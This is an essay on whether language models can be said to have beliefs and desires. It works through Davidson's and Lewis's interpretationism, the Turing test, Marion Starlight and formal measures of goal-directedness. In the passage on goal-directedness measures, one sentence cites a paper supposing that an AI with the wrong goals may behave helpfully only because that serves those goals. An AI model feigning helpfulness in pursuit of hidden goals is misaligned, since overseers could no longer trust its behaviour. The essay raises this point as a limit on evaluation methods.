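According to *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* (Gross 2012), Davidson held that there are no facts about what a speaker means beyond those fixed by the evidence of which sentences she holds true or prefers true, and in what circumstances. Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig replied that people know their own thoughts without observing themselves, so when two interpretations fit all the behaviour, one may still be right and the other wrong. Gross answers that knowing one's thoughts in a different way doesn't show that what one knows could conflict with an ideal interpretation. He thinks a better challenge comes from psycholinguistics and neuroscience, whose measurements an interpreter can't make in the field and the speaker can't get by introspection.

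### Lewis starts from the body

David Lewis gave his own version of the problem in *Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974), published a few pages after Davidson's 1974 essay in the same volume of *Synthese*. Lewis gives the interpreter every physical fact about an ordinary man called Karl, including the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what causally depends on what. From these facts, the interpreter has to derive Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Nobody could collect such evidence, but Lewis was asking what settles the facts about Karl's mind, not how people find out about them.

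Physical facts alone don't yield attitudes, so Lewis added constraints. His version of charity represents Karl as believing and wanting what we would believe and want in his place, given a shared way of learning from evidence and shared basic values. Rationalisation requires Karl's attitudes to make sense of his movements, so if his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that give him a reason to raise it. Lewis also assumed that Karl is generally truthful. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from his behaviour and evidence, and only then to interpret his words using the beliefs and desires he has when he speaks. Davidson thought that nobody could settle the attitudes in any detail without interpreting the words at the same time.

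Lewis's principle of charity allows for bad luck. If someone has fed Karl forged letters all his life, an interpreter should take him to believe what the letters say. It is less clear what it would mean to be in the place of a language model, which learned from text and does not obviously share our basic values. Lewis (1983) later admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. He came to think that what a state of Karl's amounts to depends partly on what such states usually do in others like him. It is unclear which others count for a chatbot, since they could be other threads of the same model, other personas or other companies' models.

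### Reason, speech and a shared past

Davidson required more of a thinker than predictable behaviour. For one thing, he held that being largely rational is part of having beliefs and desires. He therefore had to explain how people can deceive themselves and act against their own better judgement. His answer was that a mind contains partly independent structures of belief and desire, so someone can accept each of two contradictory propositions as long as he keeps them apart. A chatbot that contradicts itself from one thread to the next differs from a self-deceived person, though it might look like an extreme case of the same thing. The person's separate structures share one body and one past, whereas one thread normally has no effect on another.

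In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson also argued that only creatures with language can think. To have a belief, one must have some idea of what it would be for the belief to be mistaken. That requires the concept of belief, which we get from interpreting other people's speech. He discussed a dog that barks up an oak after the cat has gone up another tree. We say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe the cat is in the oldest tree in sight? Nothing the dog does seems to settle such questions, and Davidson thought that without answers to many of them the belief has no definite content. He admitted that he could not prove that language was the only way to grasp the difference between belief and truth. Many readers find it easier to doubt his argument than to deny that dogs and babies want things.

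Davidson had no proof, so he offered an analogy with surveying. Sighting a distant object from one position gives its direction but not its distance, and a second sighting from elsewhere fixes the distance. Similarly, when a child learns to say "table", many things help cause her word, including the table, the light it reflects and the nerve endings in her eyes. Her mother responds to the same table and to the child's response. The two lines of causes meet at the table, and Davidson held that this makes the word about tables. He called this triangulation. It narrows the options less than he hoped, because the two lines also meet at the side of the table that faces both mother and child.

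In 1987 Davidson illustrated the importance of history with a story. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson denied that the replica recognises anyone, since it has never met them, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

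On this view, present behaviour is not enough for having desires, however well an interpretation fits it. The parity argument would then need an extra condition about the past, which humans meet and a machine may or may not. This condition excludes less than it seems to. If Swampman went on living among Davidson's friends, he would soon have his own history with them, and it would be odd to insist that he still meant nothing after ten years.

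### Davidson on Turing's test

Davidson applied these ideas to computers himself. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can think by having someone exchange typed messages with it and with a person. The machine passes if the questioner can't tell which is which. In *Turing's test*, Davidson (1990) rejected the proposal. According to Cavell's summary, he held that a pass would be evidence that the machine has the syntax of its language right, but not that it means anything by its words. To find out whether it does, an interpreter has to see which things in their shared world cause the machine's responses, and the machine needs a history of dealing with people and things.

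Davidson objected that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas Turing's critics often complain that he looked only at outward behaviour. Davidson didn't think that inspecting the program would make up for this. In a companion essay, he compared knowing a computer's program to knowing the physiology of a nervous system, and argued that neither by itself justifies crediting the computer or creature with a largely rational network of concepts. He allowed that a system might contain representations of goals and strategies even if we couldn't interpret it as having those goals and strategies. By that standard, the sentence about a party in Isabella's memory file would not show that she wanted one.

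Davidson therefore allowed that machines might think, but only if they act in a world they share with us. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this reasoning entirely fallacious. He grants that some concepts require causal contact with the things they are concepts of, but denies that rationality itself therefore requires causal contact with the world. The concept of a prime number seems to support him, since nobody has causal contact with prime numbers. Davidson could reply that people learned to talk about numbers from other people, in a world with things to count. The question is then whether that background is part of what thinking is or only the way humans happen to acquire the ability to think.

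### Reading a language model as English

An interpreter can easily apply charity to the output of a good language model. Read as English, most of it is true and consistent, so she can immediately credit the model with mostly true and consistent beliefs. With the man and the rabbits, she had to find the reading that made his words true, whereas here she starts with English. The model produces true sentences largely because it learned from people who wrote true sentences, some of them prompted by actual rabbits. An encyclopedia is also largely true and coherent, but nobody credits it with beliefs.

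Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this suspicion with a thought experiment about a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, they say, a network trained on the community's writings would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights and output as one trained on ours. They conclude that a network responds to statistical properties of text and not to what makes the text understandable. But the details of the example are hard to fill in. If these people lived in our world and used "snow" to mean grass, their sentence "Snow is white" would be false, and so would many other sentences in their libraries. An interpreter who found so many falsehoods would suspect her translation. A cleverer exchange of meanings might keep every sentence true, but then it would fit the writings of English speakers equally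 well.

The suspicion is still right about where the truth in the output comes from, but that alone can't settle the matter. A child also learns the word "rabbit" from people who already use it correctly. The important question is whether she goes on to use it for rabbits that nobody has pointed out to her, and we can ask the same of a model. Many current models accept pictures, so an interpreter can take new photographs of a rabbit and a stone and see what the model calls each.

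The interpreter can get better evidence from a coding agent. She deletes a line from a file, watches the agent run the tests, and checks whether it reports a failure and traces it to the missing line. Then she restores the line. If the agent's reports follow these changes, she has the sort of evidence she had about "Gavagai", though only about files that both can inspect and change. The evidence is weaker if the agent forgets everything afterwards, because Davidson wanted a longer history of interaction than a single session.

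### Marion Starlight

Newly coined names provide another test, because the training text contains no earlier use of them to copy. Lederman and Mahowald first strengthen the idea that language models only pass on what people have written. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because its words descend from words that someone wrote about him. A program that drew single words at random from a library would produce a sensible sentence only by luck, and that sentence would mean no more than one formed in sand by the wind. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a modern model's new sentences can have secondhand meaning, because the model also inherits understandability from its data.

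New names are harder to explain in this way. In one test, Lederman and Mahowald had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the life. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but if the name is new, nobody had used it to refer to him before. In their cleaner example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and then names its parts, so the things named are as new as the names.

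They consider several people whose intentions might supply the meaning. People rate a chatbot's answers during its later training, but a model without that training could probably do the task too. Its makers may have intended it to talk, or only to measure how probable sentences are, and it seems odd for the meaning of a name to depend on which. A user intends the name to refer to somebody, but a computer could send the same prompt by accident. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, although it is then hard to explain why writing made by the wind has no meaning when someone reads it.

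Lederman and Mahowald use a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, on which introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If the model has such an intention, the problem disappears. Interpretationists can say that it does, because attributing one to it makes sense of what it writes. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they have some sympathy with the view that the new names don't mean anything.

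Hattiangadi and Schoubye address the photocopier argument but not the new names, though their position implies an answer about them. They say any meaning in a chatbot's output is "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, much as they might with an ant's track. On their view, if a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", no intention of its own settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They support this partly by claiming that the network encodes "bat" as the same vector in either case, but that is true only of the input. Later layers change each word's representation according to the words around it, so "bat" is represented differently next to "wings" than next to "cricket".

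An interpretationist would ask the model a further question. If it then advises opening the window at dusk and wearing gloves, the animal reading predicts its advice and the cricket reading doesn't. Pretence explains why a reader finds the opening sentence meaningful, but not why the later ones fit it. The evidence from Marion Starlight is of the same kind, but it is modest, because an intention to call Robespierre by a new name for one paragraph is much less than a desire that lasts for days and persists despite obstacles.

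### Too many minds

Davidson's demands led him to attribute minds sparingly, and critics say that interpretationism without them attributes minds too freely. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita notes that someone can coherently explain a robot vacuum cleaner's rounds by supposing that it wants to find the dust, but he denies that this explanation describes anything real. Similarly, he says that the chess computer Deep Blue may only be crunching data when we say that it ponders a move. He argues that words such as "want" and "believe" normally refer to states of living minds and brains, and that philosophers don't agree on what those states are even in people.

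Interpretationists can answer the objection that their view gives a vacuum cleaner desires. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to derive. By these standards, a few rules about walls, dirt and battery charge explain the vacuum cleaner's behaviour at least as well as a desire does. They treat ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in the same way. It might fool somebody for an hour, but anyone who knows that it works like a lookup table can also predict its blunders.

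Nobody has an accurate and easy-to-use alternative to describing large language models in terms of beliefs. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training explain this in principle, but we can explain it in one step by supposing that the model believes Lu is a historian. Lederman and Mahowald do not expect the belief to vanish once engineers understand the network better, because the new explanations are likely to be as unwieldy as explanations of human behaviour from neuroscience.

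DeVita would replace talk of beliefs and desires with what he calls cognitive graphs, diagrams of how a system gets from a query to an output. In the graph that replaces desire, the system finds the relevant information, ranks the possible outputs and returns the highest. But it ranks them "relative to some goal", so the graph leaves open the original question of what it is for a machine to have a goal.

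He is also dissatisfied with Chalmers's more cautious proposal, on which a system has a quasi-desire when we can interpret it as desiring something, whether or not it really does. He thinks explanations that appeal to quasi-desires are hollow, and psychological only in name. An interpretationist would object instead that the proposal is too cautious, because a quasi-desire that explains everything a desire would is already a desire.

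## How to tell a goal from a description that fits anything

In DeVita's cognitive graph, a machine ranks its outputs relative to some goal. This description is informative only if there are goals the machine doesn't have, yet it is easy to find a goal that fits any behaviour. Economists and computer scientists write a goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system wants more. Take a complete record of what something did, and write a utility function that gives this record a 1 and every other possible record a 0. Anything does as well as possible by a function written for it in this way, including a rock lying still or a man falling downstairs. An even simpler function gives every record a 0, which makes all behaviour optimal. Computer scientists trying to infer goals from behaviour encountered this function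 in the late 1990s, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

Dennett's rule about short descriptions excludes many of these goals. Suppose an animal chooses between a left and a right door a hundred times and its choices look like coin flips. Listing them takes 100 bits. The tailor-made utility function also has to list them to single them out, so it takes 100 bits plus a few more for "do exactly this". In general, if a utility function has a single best course of action, searching for that course recovers the behaviour, so the function can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The function that gives everything a 0 is very short, but it fits all 2¹⁰⁰ possible records equally well, so the choices still take 100 bits to list.

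The rock is harder to exclude. "It wants to lie still" is far shorter than a list of what the rock does at each of a hundred moments, but "it lies still" is at least as short. So a description that mentions a goal has to beat the best description that doesn't, as well as the list.

### Goals against mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They describe a "device" by how it responds to its inputs and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. Let M be the probability that mechanical descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the ones under consideration, and let G be the same average for the goals. For an observer who starts with even odds,

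P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + M)

A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain the shape of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the setting". The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But describing it mechanically means listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

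They tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A mechanical description gives the probability of each next move, based on the kind of cell the triangle faces and the direction of its last move. In a goal-based description, the triangle usually takes a shortest route to one particular balloon. The probabilities in both descriptions convert into bits, so we can compare them with the plain list, which takes two bits per move because there are four directions.

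| What the triangle did | Moves | Bits to list the moves | Bits with a mechanism | Bits with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 25 | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 66 | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moved at random | 100 | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The shortest route to the blue balloon takes 36 moves, so the triangle was a poor navigator. The goal description still beat the mechanism description by almost 17 bits, which puts the odds that the triangle was an agent at nearly 100,000 to one. For the random moves, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. That figure is misleading because the formula only compares the two kinds of description, and neither does better than the list.

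People also change their minds. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. Describing this path took 93 bits with a mechanism and 133 with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a small penalty for each change, the goal-based description took 44 bits. Without the penalty, a goal-based description could fit any path by assigning a new goal at every step.

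The comparison depends heavily on which mechanical descriptions are allowed. If any computer program counts, then a program that works out the shortest route to a balloon and follows it is also a mechanical description. It is longer than "it wants the balloon" by the length of a route planner, which is a fixed number of bits however long the behaviour goes on. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because planning doesn't count against the goal-based description, so they suggest giving goals with long descriptions an even lower prior probability. They call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Describing behaviour by goals is more useful to someone who already knows how to work out means to ends, as every human observer does,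 than to someone who would first have to build a planner.

### If actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to measuring agency by compression. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour takes one bit to describe and can't be compressed further. Compression also depends only on what the system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it stops the water as well as something that was trying to. The rock is not the best example, because "it stays put" is already a short mechanical description. But the point holds for any complicated object that by accident does the best thing in every observed situation.

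Their alternative is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse stands on the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading three times out of four and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and on the left otherwise. A mouse that heads right gets it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The cheese was its reason for heading right if it switches to heading left, but not if it keeps heading right and its success falls to 30%. We can test the woman who takes coffee in the same way, by swapping the buttons on the drinks machine.

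The method also separates ends from means. The mouse also adapts when the ice changes, so it may simply like the right-hand square. To test this, the experimenter gives it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Humans pass easily, since they usually adapt once they know that their actions have new consequences, and we can tell them. A thermostat fails, because if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The finished program usually won't adapt, but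 training would have produced a different program if its actions had had different consequences.

Fixed weights don't rule out a language model having goals of its own, because a system can adapt without any change to its weights if it can take in new information. If a coding agent reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stops using it, the agent has done what the mouse did, only faster. Plenty of what people do, however, fails the test. For example, a knee jerks when a doctor taps it, whatever the jerk leads to.

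*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats two conditions on agency as essentially equivalent: that it is useful to describe a system as having goals, and that the system adapts robustly to achieve them. A thermostat seems to meet only the first. In an ordinary house, it is useful to think "it wants the room at 20 degrees", even though the thermostat would fail to keep it there if its wiring changed. An interpretationist has to decide how unusual a situation can be for failure in it to still count against the desire.

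### How much better than chance

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, came to think that its procedure depends too much on the person drawing the causal model. That person decides which variables describe a mouse's situation and which describe the rules governing it, and the procedure can find an agent in one model of the mouse and none in another. It also gives only a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing when it helps to predict behaviour, and uses it to define a numerical measure of goal-directedness.

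1. Choose the decision to explain and a candidate utility function.
2. For every level of success that is possible, find the most random way of behaving that achieves exactly that level. This assumes nothing about the system except that it pursues the goal with that much success.
3. Of all these ways of behaving, take the one that best predicts the actual choices, and measure how much better it does than treating all options as equally likely.

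The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the largest value that

average of [log *q*(choice) − log (1 / number of options)]

reaches for any *q* found in step 2, where *q*(choice) is the probability *q* gives to the choice the system actually made.

Suppose food lies behind one of two doors, equally often behind each, and an animal that can smell it takes the door with the food nine times out of ten. A predictor that gives the food door probability *q* scores

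0.9 × log₂ *q* + 0.1 × log₂ (1 − *q*) + 1

This is highest at *q* = 0.9, where it is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Bar code saved the same amount per dot in Dennett's frames at 10% noise. A predictor who assumes that the animal always finds the food scores infinitely badly, because that assumption gives zero probability to the one choice in ten that misses it. Step 2 therefore has to cover every level of success. An animal that flips a coin scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. In their example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 (0.28 bits), and a perfect mouse scores 0.69 (1 bit).

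Doubling every number in the utility function, or adding ten to each, leaves the score unchanged, as it should. If nothing the system does affects the outcome, the score is 0. An animal that avoids the food nine times out of ten also scores 0.53, because its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, since a longer task gives more chances to see that success is no accident.

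They avoid the triviality problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function, so that it can reward only what the actions bring about. This excludes "it wants to do exactly what it did". For the same reason, they say, there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. With a coding agent, one would look at whether the tests pass.

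The comparison with chance is weaker than the one Orseau and colleagues make. If a board is tilted at random to the left or right, a marble on it rolls to the lower side every time. It scores a full bit for the goal of getting low, the same as the perfect mouse. "Marbles roll downhill" explains its path just as well, but the score doesn't reflect such rival explanations.

The measure also cannot distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome, as long as any utility function over it is allowed. A woman who wants coffee will score at least as high for wanting a full cup under the machine as for wanting the coffee. Cutting the link between the square and the cheese separated means from end for the mouse on the ice, but watching the woman use a working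 machine does not, however long we watch.

In experiments on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, a simulated walker that took the best route to a single goal square scored 37.8. When the goal was enlarged to four squares, the score of the best route fell to 18.9, since more ways of walking now succeed. But when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker, the score stayed at about 35. The walker always made for the nearest squares, so a goal that covers only those predicts it better than the goal it was actually pursuing. More worryingly, a walker that made random moves a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true goal. The likely reason is that the measure treats serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, while this walker made both equally often. People also make mistakes regardless of how serious they are (they drop phones as well as pencils),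 so the score depends partly on how a system fails as well as on its goal.

All of these scores come from situations where someone has observed the system. Two nearly identical systems can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. A goal may also predict well in one setting only because it usually occurs alongside the system's real goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because being helpful serves those goals.

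### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. In one of their mathematical examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. They take this to show that the definition is too permissive. But the definition gives all those strategies a score of 0, so none of them counts as having a goal. They reply in a footnote that a score of 0 isn't quite the absence of a goal, since 0 is also the maximum here. The example does show that a low score can't establish that a goal is missing. A hungry mouse in an empty maze still wants cheese, and a prisoner in a locked cell may want to leave. Adding cheese or unlocking the door would help reveal these goals. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat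 their score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

Behaviour may also leave open exactly what the mouse wants. It could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test whether it would run for cream cheese, or for cheese it could only eat tomorrow, but there is always a finer question that its behaviour so far may not have settled. The same is true of people. The woman at the drinks machine wants coffee, but there may be no answer to whether she wants this brand until the office changes supplier.

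Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse now has to predict the other, so if one walks away from the cheese, the other must decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is a serious practical limit, since real AI agents deal with people and with one another. But as they say, failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. Poker players successfully attribute desires and bluffs to one another without any exact calculation.

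Looking inside the system instead brings different assumptions. Two systems, or even two parts of one system, may pursue cheese by different internal means, in which case no single inner sign marks the goal. A goal may also depend on the surroundings. A mouse could be after cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to a thousand simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because goals are not directly encoded, but they allow that the classifier may be to blame. Raw weights are also hard to compare, because two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order. The work they criticise, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, used the networks' activity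 as they ran, not their weights. An interpretationist would not expect one inner sign for each goal anyway.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as tools with limited uses, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They claim that a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property that the system has on its own. Dennett would have agreed that a score describes this fit, but he would have asked what it adds to deny that the score describes a property that the system has on its own.

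### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that agency always depends on what they call a reference frame. They divide agency into four parts and say that each depends on a choice somebody makes: where the system ends and its surroundings begin (is a person's walking stick part of the person?), which causes to consider when asking whether the system is the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal (the part they call normativity), and what counts as adapting.

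1. For every system with inputs and outputs, there is some goal that its behaviour serves. One can say that a rock wants to convince all observers that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants it to be 20 degrees.
2. If that were enough, everything would have goals. So a system has a goal, in the sense that matters for agency, only if it pursues one meaningfully.
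3. Its behaviour alone doesn't separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. One has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, or Dennett's question of whether it is useful to explain the system by a goal.
4. The choice of principle is arbitrary.
5. Therefore whether a system is goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Step 4 doesn't follow from them, because we can need a principle and still have a reason to prefer one over another. Abel and colleagues don't argue for step 4 separately, and they later describe it as an open question which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that one could choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If that is possible, the choice isn't arbitrary. For example, their broken thermostat can be described as "it always sends the same signal", which is as short as any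 goal, and it does nothing about the cold if someone opens a window. If the test included an open window, the thermostat would have no goal under almost any principle that anyone has seriously proposed.

The principles give different answers about a working thermostat. Dennett allowed it a few beliefs and desires, but Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. The principles also differ on whether a trained program is an agent by itself or only together with its training. Kenton and colleagues point out that leaving a variable out can also change the result. If the model of the mouse omits the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Abel and colleagues are right that no observation settles such cases until someone has said what question they are asking.

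The term "reference frame" comes from physics. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. It isn't yet clear whether there are similar rules for agency, because Abel and colleagues leave it to future work to define their frames mathematically.

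### Which goals to consider

Researchers can use MacDermott and colleagues' method to pick the best-fitting goal from a list of candidates, and the score then depends on the list. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents this as the answer to the worry that goals are only interpretations, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidates. Being explicit is good, but a researcher can be just as explicit about a silly list. The paper also calls a system goal-directed if its behaviour comes close to maximising some function, which is true of every system unless the functions are restricted.

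Adding a candidate goal can never lower the best score, so with enough candidates anything will look purposeful. Suppose a researcher has a thousand unrelated candidate goals, each of which favours one door or the other on every trial, and watches an animal that chooses by coin flip. After twenty trials, there is about a 72% chance that at least one goal agrees with seventeen or more of the choices. Describing the choices with a goal that matches seventeen of them saves 7.8 bits over listing them one by one. But specifying which of the thousand goals it was takes ten bits, so the full description is about two bits longer than the list.

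If an animal finds the food eighteen times out of twenty, describing food as its goal saves 10.6 bits, barely more than the ten bits needed to pick food from the thousand candidates. After two hundred trials at the same rate, the description has saved 106 bits, and the ten bits hardly matter. The coin-flipper's lucky goal will be right only about half the time on the new trials. Somebody who started with a million candidates would need twenty bits instead of ten and would reach the same conclusion slightly later. So the choice of list matters when evidence is scarce, but matters less as evidence grows.

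More trials don't always help to choose between two goals. If the food always has the same smell, two hundred trials fit "it wants the food" and "it wants to be near the smell" equally well. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to separate the smell from the food, for instance by putting them behind different doors. The methods could therefore be combined by scoring a goal on how well it predicts behaviour after the experimenter has changed what the actions lead to. MacDermott and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their measure, and it would also expose many of the goals that fit only by accident.

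This relativity applies to people too. Anyone who wonders whether a woman wants coffee has already chosen to look at drinks rather than her finger movements, has a few candidates in mind, and has decided which mornings count. She is perfectly goal-directed relative to her own movements, just as the rock is. Abel and colleagues make their claims about nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, including people. So if dependence on a frame meant that machines don't really have goals, it would mean that people don't either.

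In practice, a person's boundaries and possible goals are easier to identify than a chatbot's. We agree about where a person ends, apart from cases like a walking stick, and we start with a good list of candidate goals because we also get hungry, cold and bored. For a chatbot, an observer has to decide whether to look at the thread, the persona or the whole model, and nobody knows how much of the human list applies. But software is easier to experiment on. Computing MacDermott and colleagues' score requires trying out different ways of behaving in the same environment, and an experimenter can start a software agent from the same point a thousand times and change one thing each time. No one can do this with a person's career or marriage, so a colleague who says she took a job for the money can't rerun the decision with lower pay to check.

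## How steady desires are in trained networks and in people

Restarting a software agent a thousand times from the same point also shows how often it does something different. A chatbot may take opposite sides of a question in two new conversations, or change its answer when a user rephrases the question slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein worry about this instability. We credit a person with a goal partly because she pursues it by many different means, and it is hard to credit a system with a goal that seems to change with the phrasing.

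Two conflicting orders in a café show that a customer is fickle only if the same customer placed both. The objection that AI desires are unsteady therefore depends on what counts as the same AI from one conversation to the next.

### The conversation as the owner of the desire

*Where is the Mind?* lists five conditions that Chalmers sets for whatever we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. It must process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and form a single system. He thinks the model itself fails, partly because its weights stay the same throughout a conversation while the thing we talk to changes. The hardware also fails, because a company may send one user's successive messages to servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several people's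 conversations at once.

In a summary for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the things we interact with quasi-agents and ties each one to a thread of conversational memory. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, and none of them is the cart, but a shopper can put things in it and find them there later. Chalmers prefers the thread to the narrower idea of one model running in one conversation because some services switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. On his view, the user is still talking to the same individual after the switch.

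The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a language model lasts through a conversation in the way steady desires would require. The model runs its whole network once for each token, and he thinks too little connects one run to the next, only the transcript and similar weights. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. *Where is the Mind?* replies that much more than the transcript carries over. At every layer, the network stores an index entry (a "key") and some content (a "value") for each token. At a later token, it forms a "query", compares it with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. By the paper's count, when Llama 3 70B has a hundred earlier tokens to draw on, it uses 64,000 such links to predict the next one.

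The paper also uses this reply against Chalmers. After a switch between models, the second model cannot use the keys and values the first one stored, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning. The paper therefore favors the view that a switch introduces a new individual.

An interpretationist can settle by experiment whether a desire can be attributed to a conversation thread. Suppose a chatbot is haggling over a used car for a user and has refused to pay more than £4,000. Halfway through, the company replaces the model. If the new model keeps to the same limit and uses similar tactics, one desire predicts the behaviour before and after the switch, and it makes sense to attribute that desire to the thread. If the new model accepts the next offer above £4,000, it doesn't make sense to do so.

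*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the user a larger part by proposing that the mind belongs to a character, which emerges as a person and one or more models anticipate each other's behavior. This fits the fact that a chatbot's apparent wishes often develop along with the user's hints. It also suggests a harder test of whether the character keeps its wish when the user stops playing along. In Smallville, Isabella's tendency to accept other people's suggestions would have counted against her in such a test.

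### Does a smaller unit make steadiness too easy?

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the instability objection by suggesting that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which fits well with the thread view. If you ask a model for poems on Monday and start a game of chess with it on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry but wants to beat you. Chess is difficult, and the best explanation of why this agent plays it well may be that it is trying to win.

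Taken far enough, this reply would make anything count as steady, because a unit that lasts for a single answer can never contradict itself. *Where is the Mind?* discusses the work of Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who therefore require that a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires predicts the unit's behavior well, and that we do not divide the system too finely.

Suppose someone opens a hundred new threads and asks each one whether it would rather play chess or write a poem, and half of them choose chess. If we treat each thread as an agent with its own desire, listing those desires takes 100 bits, the same as listing the answers. Now suppose each thread faces twenty such choices and always sticks with its first answer. Listing every answer takes 2,000 bits, while stating one desire for each thread still takes 100. Desires that belong to threads can therefore be real patterns,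 but only when threads last long enough for a desire to show up in more than one choice. Orseau and colleagues' small penalty for every change of goal has the same effect.

When the user says "let's play chess", the agent's goal can be predicted from the request, so describing it takes almost no further information. The desire can still belong to the agent, just as a chess tutor who plays because somebody asked her to still tries to win. A more serious worry, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Millière, is that an agent's behaviour is shaped by its original training on text, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. Its apparent goals may therefore be a patchwork. To find out, an experimenter has to make these influences conflict and see whether the same one prevails each time.

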